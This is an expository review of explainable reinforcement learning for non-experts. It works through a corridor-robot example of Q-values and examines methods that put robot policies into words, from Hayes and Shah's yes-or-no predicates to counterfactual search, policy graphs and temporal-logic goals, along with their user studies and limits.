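# Explaining robot and reinforcement-learning policies to people who are not experts

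## What a learned policy is and why it is hard to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it reward. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state it can be in. Engineers decide what to reward, but nobody writes the policy itself, and few people can read it. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable. The field is no longer small, and Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* that the field has given too little attention to people without training in the subject.

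### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot starts in the second cell from the left in a corridor five cells long. The run ends when it reaches either end. If it goes left, it reaches the left end on its first step and earns 10. If it goes right, it earns nothing for two steps and then 100 on the third, when it reaches the right end.

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the cell the robot is in. An action is something the robot can do there, moving left or right. A transition is the change of state that follows an action. Every transition in this corridor is certain, but on a wet floor the robot might slip, so an action could lead to any of several states, each with some probability. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome: 10, 100, and zero for everything else. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical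 form for a task of this kind. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process.

The word "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. A state can describe something other than position. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a can-collecting robot decides whether to search, wait or recharge, and its only two states are high battery and low battery.

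Most agents count a distant reward for less than a near one. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, because each further step of delay multiplies the reward by it once more. An agent that expects rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on adds them up as

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is the discount. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With a discount of 0.9, going left from the start has a Q-value of 10. Going right has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 100, which is 81. The robot picks the larger number and goes right. The same sum for the other two cells, on the assumption that the robot acts as well as it can after its first move, completes the table.

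| Cell | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 81 |
| Middle | 72.9 | 90 |
| Next to the right end | 81 | 100 |

Nobody types these six numbers in. In Q-learning, a common algorithm that Saulières sets out, the agent corrects its table after every step. It moves the value of the action it has just taken towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

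Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s and a are the old state and the action, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the table starts at zero and each correction is applied in full (α = 1). The first time the robot reaches the right end, only the entry for the last cell changes, to 100. On its second run to the right end, the middle cell's entry becomes 90, and on its third, the start cell's becomes 81. If the robot has tried the left end in the meantime, the start cell holds 10 for going left and 0 for going right until that third run, so the robot has to try some actions that look worse, because if it always took the larger number it would never find the 100.

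The finished table determines everything the robot does in this corridor, and a bystander who reads 10 and 81 can predict that it will go right. But the table doesn't show why. The 81 could also come from a reward of 81 on the first step or 90 on the second. The 100 may itself be a sum, say 120 for a delivered parcel less 20 for blocking a fire door, and nobody could recover those two reward factors (the separable parts of a reward function) from the total. Nobody could recover the discount from the 81 either, though it affects the choice. At 0.3 instead of 0.9, going right would be worth only 9, and the same robot with the same rewards would turn left.

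This compactness is convenient for the agent. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that good Q-values let an agent choose the best action without knowing which states will follow. The robot therefore needs no record of what lies at the end of the corridor. A person can't find the reason for the robot's choice in the table, because the table doesn't contain that information.

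The six numbers are also useless outside the cases they cover. If a nurse parks a trolley in the middle cell, the robot is in a state (start cell, trolley ahead) that has no row in the table, so we can't use the table to predict whether it will wait, push or turn back.

### Why a neural network makes this worse

If a policy is stored as a table, a person can read all of it row by row, but real tasks have too many states for that. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts the number of states in backgammon at about 10²⁰. If a robot arm's state includes the angle and speed of every joint, there is no natural way to list its states, because those values vary continuously.

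The usual remedy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which takes in a state and outputs Q-values or an action. It has far fewer weights than the task has states, so each weight affects the output for many states. This sharing allows the robot to act sensibly in a state it has never met. It also makes the network close to unreadable, because no weight corresponds to just the start cell or the fire door, and changing one weight can alter behaviour in states nobody was considering. An engineer can still enter a state and see which action results, but only for the states she thinks to try.

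A robot's good record is weak evidence of how it will act in rare situations, because training concentrates on the states that come up often. Sutton and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played with exceptional skill but, they suggest, may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, because games between strong players never reach them. Similarly, someone who watches a robot do well for a month sees mainly the states it usually meets, and so gets little evidence of how it would respond to a child running into the corridor.

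Training only policies that people can read, such as decision trees or short programs, gives non-experts part of what they need. The corridor table, for example, is fully readable but leaves out the reasons. *TREX* (2026) uses the field's common label for this approach, intrinsic explainability, and contrasts it with post-hoc methods, which explain an opaque agent after its training. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one.

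### Who the non-expert is

Here, a non-expert is someone who works with or near an agent and has no training in reinforcement learning. These people have rather different needs, and the fullest attempt to sort them comes from the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Its draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), separates end users, bystanders and the general public from experts such as safety certifiers and accident investigators. It uses "explainability" only for the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The draft became IEEE Standard 7001-2021, and researchers have begun to apply it. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* followed its provisions for non-experts in deciding how much the robot should tell people.

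A co-worker who shares a task with a robot has to anticipate its next move and is often the first to see it go wrong. With such co-workers in mind, Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, aimed for descriptions that would help non-experts diagnose faults.

Because a machine follows its operator's orders, the operator's misunderstandings can lead it to make mistakes. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes a person who commands a fleet of search-and-rescue drones and sends one on a route beyond its range. The operator needs to be told that the plan will fail and why.

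Bystanders have no task to do and may not have agreed to be there. The draft standard sets a very low first level for them, which is that the system should be easy to recognize as a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system records.

The public needs to understand such machines well enough to argue about what they should do. Takagi and colleagues contrast a self-driving car with an ordinary prototype, which expert test drivers can judge. How a car should drive itself raises moral questions on which, in their view, everyone should have a say.

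Non-experts cannot repair the agent, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) treats this as the central difficulty. An engineer who dislikes a policy can retrain it, but a user can only learn what caused a failure and adjust to it, or perhaps rearrange the surroundings so that the agent behaves better. The paper raises this last possibility but does not test it.

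### Mental models and fidelity

To adjust to an agent, a person predicts what will happen using a mental model, her own picture of how the agent or the task works. Someone who knows about the 10 in the corridor but not the 100 will predict that the robot goes left, and when it goes right, she will think it is broken. The same gap in knowledge can also make her do her own task badly. Tabrez and colleagues draw a small grid with 10 in one corner and 100 in another, and observe that an agent unaware of the 100 will rationally head for the 10.

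Researchers can score people's mental models of an agent, though only crudely. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) scored those of 124 participants who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Participants saw either a map of the agent's attention, bars for the types of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both scored significantly better than those who saw neither.

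Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy actually does, regardless of what a reader understands from it. "The robot always goes right" has perfect fidelity in the corridor. "The robot goes to the nearer reward" sounds more like a reason, but it is wrong in the start cell, gives no answer in the middle cell (two steps from either end) and is correct only in the last cell. A person can believe a low-fidelity explanation and feel that she understands the policy. A printout of every weight in a network would have perfect fidelity but teach her nothing. Fidelity also depends on which states the comparison includes. An explanation may match the policy in all the common states and fail in the rare ones, which may be the ones that matter to a bystander.

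### Explaining a decision and explaining a policy

The user of a care robot might ask it, "Why did you do that?" or "What would you do if I fell down?" Winfield and colleagues, who pose both questions, treat an answer to the second as a higher level of explainability because it lets the user predict how the robot will behave in situations that have not happened yet.

The first question calls for an explanation of one decision. In the corridor, "it went right because 100 lies three steps that way" would answer it, but would not explain what the robot does from any other cell. A policy explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states, and can be as simple as "from anywhere in this corridor, it goes right". The literature calls these two kinds local and global explanations. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) says people want global explanations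 so they can judge what an agent is capable of, choose between agents, and decide when to trust a recommendation. A global explanation short enough to take in must leave out most states, and the same paper gives the large number of states as the reason these explanations are hard to produce.

Most explanation methods were developed for systems such as image classifiers, which make a single judgement. Even one decision by a learned policy is harder to explain. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of feature attribution, a technique that marks which parts of the input influenced an output. Applied to a robot's policy, it may show that the view to the right influenced the step to the right, but not how that step serves the robot's longer-term goal or how the robot will cope with what comes next.

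Researchers do not agree on where to draw the line between local and global explanations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) defines local explanations as those of specific decisions and global ones as those that convey, among other things, the policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes the work of Hayes and Shah as a policy-level explanation, while *ASQ-IT* (2023) classes it as local, probably because their system answers both general and targeted questions. Saulières finds no consensus on how to classify the field and adds a third target between the single action and the whole policy, namely one particular sequence of interactions, such as a single run down the corridor.

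Researchers have tried three main ways to explain a policy to non-experts. One is to describe the policy in words, as Hayes and Shah did with descriptions that a robot builds from yes-or-no tests on its state. Another is to correct the person's understanding of the task. Tabrez and colleagues had a robot infer from someone's moves which reward she had missed and then tell her about it. The third is to show the behaviour, either through a few well-chosen examples or, as Takagi and colleagues proposed, by reducing a whole run to a short sequence of its major states.

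## Describing a policy in words built from yes-or-no tests

Hayes and Shah start from the observation that people who work together need to know what to expect of one another, and usually find out by asking. A robot and its human co-worker, however, are unlikely to share a language in which the robot could state its plans or justify them. Hayes and Shah point out that even a co-worker who can inspect the robot's code may learn little from it, particularly if the behaviour comes from statistical training, and may not be able to find the part that affects her own work. They wanted a robot that could understand and answer questions in ordinary words.

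They also hold that people prefer verbal statements, but their evidence is weak. One of their two sources, *Formats for improving risk communication in medical tradeoff decisions* (2006), is about patients weighing medical risks. It found that people judged more accurately when they saw probabilities in a graph than when they had only text. That doesn't count directly against a sentence like "I stop when someone is in my way", which contains no probabilities. A better argument for words is that one short condition can cover thousands of states, and a listener can check it against what she sees.

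### Explaining one state at a time

Earlier researchers had produced explanations in words, but only for a single state. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) worked on a training system for power-plant operators, who must absorb a lot of information quickly in an emergency. The system recommends an action in each situation, using a Markov decision process that its designers have already solved. An expert had written explanations for these recommendations, and the researchers noticed that each began from the single variable that mattered most at that moment. In one case, the trainee should close the feed-water valve mainly because the plant is generating no power.

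The researchers then automated the search for this relevant variable. Their method takes the current state s, changes one variable X while it holds the others fixed, and measures how far the value of the state moves:

relevance(X) = max V(s′) − min V(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the states that match s in everything except possibly X, and V(s′) is the agent's expected total future reward from s′. Suppose a delivery robot's expected reward is 81. It would fall to 5 if the battery were empty but stay at 81 if the parcel were another colour, so the battery is the relevant variable.

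An alternative rule counts how many changes to a variable would alter the best action. The researchers compared both rules with the expert's choices in 30 power-plant states and found strong general agreement, with the value-based rule giving more specific results. A companion paper, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation* by Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, used the counting rule to break ties in the value-based rule and matched the expert in all 10 cases tested. The system puts the variable into a template with the recommended action, a diagram of the plant and text from a database about valves and other components. Novices get more of this text than experienced operators do.

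The companion paper also describes an experiment in which 10 potential users practised bringing a simulated plant back to normal. All received the recommended actions, and one group also received explanations. When they later faced similar situations without help, the group that had seen explanations did significantly better. The expert had written those explanations by hand, so the experiment is evidence that good explanations help trainees, but it does not show whether the automatic ones do.

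Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, looked further ahead than the effect of one variable. They asked why an action is the best one available, and answered by listing what it is likely to lead to. The value of a policy from a given starting state is a sum over states:

V = Σ λ(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward in state s and λ(s) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit s, with later visits counting for less because of the discount. An explanation is sufficient if the terms it lists are enough to prove that the action beats every alternative, even when every unlisted term takes its worst possible value. It is minimal if no shorter list would do.

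For the corridor robot in its start cell, one term is enough. Going right leads to the right end with a discounted frequency of 0.81, which contributes 81 to the value of going right, compared with 10 for going left. The program would print something like "going right is likely to take you to the right end about 0.81 times, which is higher than any other action". This wording would be strange to a bystander because the robot is certain to get there, and Khan and colleagues accept that users may need an explanation of discounting. A short proof can also leave out something a person would want to know. If the 100 already included the 20-point penalty for blocking a fire door, the reward for the parcel alone would still justify going right, and the explanation would not mention the door.

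The proofs were short when Khan and colleagues tried the method on two systems, one that advises undergraduates on courses and one that decides when to prompt a person with dementia who is washing their hands. No proof for the course adviser needed more than two terms. The handwashing system had 19 possible terms, and no proof needed more than six across 382 starting states.

They also showed the course explanations to 37 students, each of whom saw three that the program had generated and two from human advisers. In 59% of the 111 responses to the generated explanations, the student could understand the explanation without more information, and in 71% the student said it added something useful to the decision. Students at first disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds on nine. Most found the human advisers' explanations easier to understand. Many also wanted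 to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so the researchers extended the program to answer that.

Both methods need a full specification of the decision process, including the probability of every outcome. Each answer also applies to only one state, so an operator who wants to know when the system would tell her to close the valve has to ask about one state after another and work out the pattern herself. Hayes and Shah set out to describe that pattern.

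### From a running program to a sentence

In this method, a programmer first annotates the robot's code to mark which functions count as actions and which variables make up the state. As the robot runs, the system logs each call to a marked function together with the state at that moment. It then turns the log into a graph in which each distinct state is a point and each action is a line from one state to the next. These steps do not require looking inside the controller, so the system can treat a neural network, a table of Q-values and a set of hand-written rules the same way.

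A person asks a question, and the system matches it to one of a few templates. The template determines which states in the graph are relevant. The result is a list of states, each consisting of raw numbers, which the system must then put into words.

Describing a policy in words requires communicable predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, each paired with a phrase that states the result. For example, a test might check whether the robot's distance sensor reads less than a metre, with the phrase "something is blocking my way". People write both the test and the phrase in advance.

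A hypothetical delivery robot has two predicates, C₁ ("I am carrying a parcel") and C₂ ("something is blocking my way"). Its log records the following behaviour.

| C₁: carrying a parcel | C₂: way blocked | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Moves on |
| No | No | Moves on |
| Yes | Yes | Waits |
| No | Yes | Turns back |

A co-worker asks, "When do you move on?" The robot moves on in the first two rows, so a literal answer would be "when I am carrying a parcel and nothing is blocking my way, or when I am not carrying a parcel and nothing is blocking my way". This is accurate, but the parcel makes no difference and the sentence should leave it out:

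(C₁ and not C₂) or (not C₁ and not C₂) = not C₂

The system finds such reductions with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for shortening logical formulas. It writes each combination as a string of digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the first two rows become 10 and 00. When two strings differ in exactly one digit, it merges them and replaces that digit with a dash, which here gives –0. The dash means that the first predicate doesn't matter. The algorithm repeats this until no more strings can merge, then picks the smallest set of strings that covers all the original combinations. If one string is enough, the answer is a single condition, possibly with several parts joined by "and"; otherwise, the answer joins two or more such conditions with "or".

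A language template then joins the name of the action to the phrase for "not C₂", and the robot answers, "I move on when nothing is blocking my way."

### Three kinds of question

The simplest kind of question is "When do you move on?" To answer it, the system divides the states in its graph into those where the robot would choose the named action and those where it wouldn't. It then looks for the shortest description that covers the first group and excludes the second. If the description didn't have to exclude the second group, it could just be "always", which is uninformative.

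The question "What will you do when something is blocking your way?" works in the opposite direction. The questioner supplies a condition, and the system translates it into predicates and collects the states that satisfy it. It then groups these states by the action the robot takes and describes each group. For the robot in the table, the answer would be that it waits when it is carrying a parcel and turns back when it isn't. The care-robot question "What would you do if I fell down?" is of this kind, but the quality of the answer depends on the log, which has no states to collect if the robot has never met the condition.

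To answer "Why didn't you move on?", the system starts from the robot's actual state and searches the nearby part of the graph for states in which the robot would have moved on. It then describes those states and the actual one, and reports the difference. If the robot was waiting with a parcel, the closest case in which it moves on is the one with a parcel and a clear way, so the answer is "Something is blocking my way. I move on when nothing is blocking my way." Searching only nearby states keeps the comparison relevant, since a state on the far side of the building would differ in many ways unrelated to the question.

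This is close to what Khan and colleagues' students had asked for, but Hayes and Shah's answer compares two situations and leaves out rewards, whereas Khan and colleagues compare what two actions are worth. Hayes and Shah's method has no good answer to "Why didn't you go left?" in the original corridor, because the robot goes right from every cell and there is no state where it goes left to compare with. The true reason is the reward of 100 at the right end, but the predicates describe only states, not what the agent gains from them.

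### The three case studies

Hayes and Shah chose three controllers that select actions in different ways. They applied the system to each and compared the descriptions it generated with an expert's.

The first is a delivery robot on a grid, trained by tabular reinforcement learning, so its policy is stored in a table, like the corridor robot's. The system worked from a log of 250 actions. A grid suits the method well because its states are distinct and many of the ideas a person would use to describe them, such as being at a certain place or holding a certain object, are already yes-or-no questions. But 250 records is a small sample for a policy with many conditions. Eight predicates allow 256 combinations of answers, so 250 records could not cover them all, even with no repeats.

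The second is CartPole, a standard test task in which a neural network pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, all of which are continuous numbers. This policy is much harder to describe with yes-or-no tests. If the pole leans slightly to the left but is swinging quickly to the right, the best push depends on how far it leans and how fast it swings, but "the pole is leaning left" and "the pole is swinging right" are both true whichever push is best. A short sentence can capture the policy's general tendency, but it will probably be wrong near the boundary where the network switches from one push to the other.

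A generated description that resembles an expert's suggests that the system picks out conditions a knowledgeable person would also pick out. This is only indirect evidence that the description is faithful to the policy, because the expert's description is also a summary, and both could be wrong about the same rare state. A stricter test would use the generated description to predict the robot's actions in states that were not in the log, then count how often the robot takes the predicted action.

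The third controller is an inspection robot whose rules were not learned through training but written by programmers as conditional logic. It still needs explaining, because a worker on a factory floor is no more likely to read its program than to read the weights of a network. This case also comes closest to the paper's goal of helping non-experts diagnose faults.

The fault is that parts are out of the robot's reach. Someone standing nearby who sees an uninspected part might think that the camera missed it, the gripper is stuck, the robot is waiting for a signal, or the program has a bug. These problems call for different people and different repairs, but the robot behaves much the same way in each case.

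A question such as "Why didn't you inspect the part?" suits this situation because answering it means comparing the failed case with the successful ones. Suppose that in both cases the robot has detected a part and its gripper is free, and the only predicate that differs is "the part is within my reach". The robot then leaves out what the cases share and gives reach as the reason. Without reading any code, the worker learns that she can leave the camera and the program alone and either move the part or find out why parts are ending up in the wrong place.

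The example also shows that the method depends on which predicates people have written. Without a test for reach, the reachable and unreachable parts would get the same answers to every test in the library, and the system could not report a difference between them. Someone who foresees that parts may be out of reach can write that predicate, but they could also have programmed the robot to flash a warning. The method is most useful when a fault is caused by a combination of ordinary conditions that nobody expected to matter together.

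### Where the sentences go wrong

A description can overstate by covering states in which the robot doesn't take the action, or understate by leaving out states in which it does.

When the predicates are too coarse, a description can include states where the robot acts differently or leave out states where it acts as described. For example, a robot's only relevant predicate might be "someone is near me", and the answer might be yes in 40 logged states. In 30 of them the person is walking towards the robot, and it slows down. In the other 10 the person is walking away, and it keeps its speed. No formula can separate the 30 states from the 10, because the predicate gives the same answer in all of them. "I slow down when someone is near me" is wrong in 10 states, and a description that avoids this error has to leave out the other 30. The shortening algorithm can't fix this because its input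 doesn't include the direction in which the person is walking. When the same combination of answers appears both in states with the action and in states without it, a programmer can tell that the library lacks a predicate.

The treatment of combinations that never occurred is harder to notice. The robot that moves on when nothing is blocking its way could be described with a third predicate, "the fire alarm is sounding". If the alarm never sounded during logging, the algorithm has two options for handling the four combinations in which it does.

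The algorithm can treat the unseen combinations as cases in which the robot does not move on. The shortest description is then "I move on when nothing is blocking my way and the fire alarm is not sounding." A listener will naturally conclude that the robot stops in a fire, which nobody has observed. The algorithm can instead treat the unseen combinations as "don't cares", which it includes or excludes to make the formula as short as possible. The alarm then drops out, leaving "I move on when nothing is blocking my way." The listener will now conclude that the robot keeps moving in a fire, which nobody has observed either.

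Hayes and Shah's pseudocode passes the algorithm a set of ones, for the states to describe, and a set of zeros, for the states to exclude. The paper doesn't name the software used for this step. Cook's *Minimizing boolean expressions* describes a Python module, qm, that takes the same kind of input. It accepts ones, zeros and don't-cares, and given any two of these sets, it infers the third. A program that supplied only ones and zeros would therefore turn every unobserved combination into a don't-care. If Hayes and Shah's system works this way, as the matching inputs suggest, it tends to overstate, and its sentences extend to situations the robot has never been in.

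This approach makes sense because many unobserved combinations are impossible, such as being at the loading bay and in the lift at once, and a formula that had to rule out each one would be long and unreadable. But an impossible combination looks the same in the log as one that has not come up yet. The second group includes a fire alarm and most other emergencies a bystander would ask about.

Don't-cares can also lead the algorithm to the wrong condition. Suppose people always block the corridor during the night shift, when the lights are off, and never during the day. In the log, "something is blocking my way" and "the lights are off" then always have the same answer. "I move on when the lights are on" fits the log and is as short as the correct description, so the algorithm could return either one. A co-worker who heard the wrong one would expect the robot to stop if somebody switched off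 the lights at noon.

More varied logs would reduce both problems. An engineer could fill in the missing combinations by running the robot in simulation with the alarm on, or with the lights off and the way clear. The system could also attach a warning, such as "I have never been in a fire", to any answer that depends on unobserved combinations, since the logs record which ones have occurred. The warnings would make the sentences longer, but the listener would know which part was a guess.

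The number of possible combinations limits how many predicates this method can handle. It doubles with each added predicate, so 10 predicates allow 1,024 combinations and 30 allow more than a billion. The running time of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm also grows exponentially, and with 32 predicates the merging step can produce over 534 trillion candidate terms. Cook notes that the algorithm is fast enough for small problems and that approximate methods usually come close to the best answer on larger ones. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) later offered a faster way to find a covering description, and other researchers have extended the approach to teams of agents or incorporated language models.

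Adding a predicate, such as one for the direction in which a person is walking, can separate states that looked alike before, but it also doubles the number of combinations, most of which the log will never contain. A small library keeps the system fast and its sentences short, but hides distinctions that may matter. The right size depends on who will use the explanations. A maintenance worker may need "the part is within my reach", while a visitor in the same building only needs to know whether the robot will stop for her.

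Hayes and Shah report no study with participants, so their work does not show whether the sentences help people who are not experts. They compared the system's output with expert descriptions, but did not ask anyone without training to use it to find a fault or predict a robot's next move. Khan and colleagues did ask 37 students about explanations, and the responses are a reason for caution about assuming that they help. In 69% of responses, the students wanted more information than the explanation gave, mostly about things like their own interests and career plans, which the system's model of the problem did not include.

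## Later ways of putting a policy into words

Hayes and Shah's method requires people to write every predicate by hand, and it describes only states that appear in the robot's log. It also explains one step at a time, so a co-worker who hears "I move on when nothing is blocking my way" still doesn't know where the robot is going. Researchers have since tried to remove each of these limits, and some have used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write the explanations.

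### Questioning the policy instead of the log

Anyone who can run the policy can fill gaps in the log, such as the fire alarm that never sounded, by trying made-up states.

Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki (2019), in *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies*, built explanations by sampling states around the current one and querying the policy for its action in each. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classes the method as model-agnostic because it works without access to the policy's inner workings.

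Suppose a delivery robot's state consists of its distance from the nearest person, its speed, its battery charge and the weight of its parcel. The robot has just slowed down. The method tries other speeds, charges and weights while keeping the person close. If the robot slows down every time, the explanation leaves out those three variables and is simply "I slowed down because a person is near me." In the title, "focused" means leaving out such irrelevant variables. "Robust" refers to the choice of words. If "near" means closer than two metres and the person is 1.99 metres away, a tiny sensor error would make the sentence false, so the method avoids explanations that depend on such borderline cases.

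In a study with 18 participants, Struckmeier and colleagues compared focused explanations with comprehensive ones, which mention every variable. The focused explanations helped people work out which variables didn't matter, but participants differed widely in the style they preferred.

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, replaced sampling with an exhaustive search. Their method applies when a state consists of separate variables with distinct values, and it needs a measure of how far apart two states are:

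d(s, s′) = Σ |x − x′| + (number of categories that differ)

The sum covers numeric variables, such as a row or column on a grid. Categories, such as a colour or a named place, count as 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The search starts from the current state and checks every state one unit away. If the policy chooses the same action in a state, the search continues outwards from there. If the action changes, the search records the state and goes no further in that direction.

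The states in which the action stays the same form the robustness region, which shows how much the state could change without affecting the decision. The recorded states closest to the starting state are the minimal counterfactuals, which show the smallest changes that would have led to another action.

One test used a simple game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives her to a destination. When the taxi is at the passenger's stop, the trained policy picks her up. The robustness region contains just three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger were one step away, the taxi would drive instead. This could be put into words as "I am picking her up because she is here, and it makes no difference where she wants to go", but the method itself produces sets of states, which Elashkin and Grumberg display as coloured maps.

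The size of a region is hard to interpret without knowing the task, because a small region is a good sign for a pickup but a bad one for driving. For the pickup, an untrained network had a region of nine apparently unrelated states, and its action was to drive into a wall. In a state where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, a half-trained policy went the wrong way and its region contained only that state, while the fully trained policy's contained 125. An engineer can tell these cases apart, but a passenger probably couldn't.

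Because the search checks every state it covers against the policy itself, it makes no errors about what the policy does in those states. They include states the robot has never encountered, so the answer about the fire alarm would no longer have to be a guess. A network that never trained on fires may do something arbitrary in one, so the answer might still be a poor guide to a sensible reaction, but it would correctly describe what the robot would do. The search takes more computing time as the region grows. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

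They tried the method on two small grid games, without participants. Evidence from related work is mixed on whether such contrasts help people. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested explanations of why a robot takes one action instead of another on 100 people recruited online, and found that they improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort. In the user study from *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, participants often preferred a complete explanation to a contrast, which is shorter because it leaves out whatever two cases share. The complete explanation was never less useful to them, as long as it was of reasonable size.

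### Borrowing the trainer's words

All these methods need somebody to supply the vocabulary. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a person speeds up training by giving the agent instructions such as "go left" while it practises. In *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent reuse these instructions to describe its own behaviour. They also objected that Hayes and Shah's approach describes single steps, which are too short for people to recognize as behaviour, and that a description built from old logs goes out of date if the robot is still learning.

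Nobody tells the agent what the instructions mean. Fukuchi and colleagues assume that when a run earned a lot of reward, the agent was probably doing what the trainer asked. They keep only the best-scoring runs and measure how the state changed over the n steps after each moment:

Δs = s(t + n) − s(t)

A clustering algorithm groups these changes by similarity, and each group is assigned the average of the instructions that accompanied its changes. To explain itself later, the agent simulates its next n steps, finds the group that matches the predicted change and outputs that group's instruction. Each explanation uses the agent's current policy, so further learning doesn't make the explanations out of date. Saulières also lists a version that does the matching with a neural network instead of a clustering algorithm.

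The researchers tested the method on a game in which a rocket has to land softly on one of three pads. A formula based on the rocket's position, rather than a live trainer, gave the instructions, which were coded as −1 for "fall to the left", 0 for "fall straight down" and 1 for "fall to the right". Because the method averages the instructions within a group, it can also produce values in between, and so express "slightly to the right", which was not one of the three instructions.

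Nine students then watched the first 20 frames of 80-frame clips, with the pads hidden, and predicted where the rocket would land. Five of them also saw the method's output. The two groups' predictions differed significantly on only two of the 20 clips. In one, the rocket started off straight and then swerved right, and the output helped by giving the students who saw it advance warning. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left, but the output stayed near zero because most of the learned groups represented movement to the right, so the students who saw it wrongly expected a straight fall.

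This is weak evidence either way. With 20 clips and the usual 5% threshold, about one significant difference would turn up by chance. The forecasts also came from the game's physics engine, which predicts the rocket's path exactly. A robot in a hospital corridor has no comparably accurate way to predict what will happen.

A shared vocabulary can also let users instruct the program. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) kept fixed sentence templates but had both sides use them. In a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros., the program fills in the templates to explain its choices, and the user fills in the same templates to say how it should behave. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that this worked for both diagnosing and repairing the program's behaviour. It is one of the few attempts to give people without training a way to change a policy they dislike.

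### From single steps to sequences and goals

People may want explanations that cover more than an agent's next action. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a study in which 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations and chose the more helpful one. They preferred explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of a single action, although the task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious.

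Policy graphs let a person follow arrows from any situation to see what usually comes next. Unlike Hayes and Shah's graph, a policy graph merges states that are alike in the respects that matter, such as those with the same answers to the predicates, and labels each arrow with the probability of moving from one merged state to the next. For example, the graph might show that when the delivery robot is carrying a parcel and the way is clear, the way stays clear nine times out of ten.

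*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced these graphs for agents of any kind. Earlier methods required either an agent simple enough to read directly or a model of the environment, which can be more complicated than the policy.

Merging states can make the graph show routes that the robot never takes. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy through the lobby to a ward, and linen from a storeroom through the same lobby to the laundry. If no predicate tests what the robot is carrying, both journeys share a single state, "in the lobby", and the graph appears to allow a trip from the pharmacy to the laundry, even though each arrow is accurate on its own.

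Even an accurate graph doesn't state what the robot is trying to achieve. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for the goal itself, and write it in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. Every explanation has the form

F(goal) and G(rule)

where F means "eventually" and G means "always". For a delivery robot, this could be "eventually I am at the right end, and I always stay at least a metre from people". People still have to write the tests inside the brackets, but the search decides how to combine them.

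The search begins with a candidate formula and turns it into a reward function that scores how well a run satisfies the formula. If the rule is to stay at least a metre from people and the robot is 1.4 metres away, the score at that moment is 0.4, and at 0.7 metres it is −0.3. The score for the whole run is the lowest of these if the rule must "always" hold, and the highest if it must "eventually" hold. The method then trains a new policy on this reward and compares the probabilities it gives to every action with those of the policy that needs explaining. This means it can also detect when the original policy gives several actions similar probabilities. If a slightly different formula produces a closer match, it becomes the new candidate, and the search stops when no such formula does better.

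Training a policy for each candidate formula takes a lot of computation, but it helps reject trivial formulas that would pass a check against recorded runs alone. For example, "Eventually I am somewhere in the building" is true of every run by every robot. A robot trained to satisfy it would not learn to go anywhere in particular, so it would behave very differently from the original and the formula would score badly.

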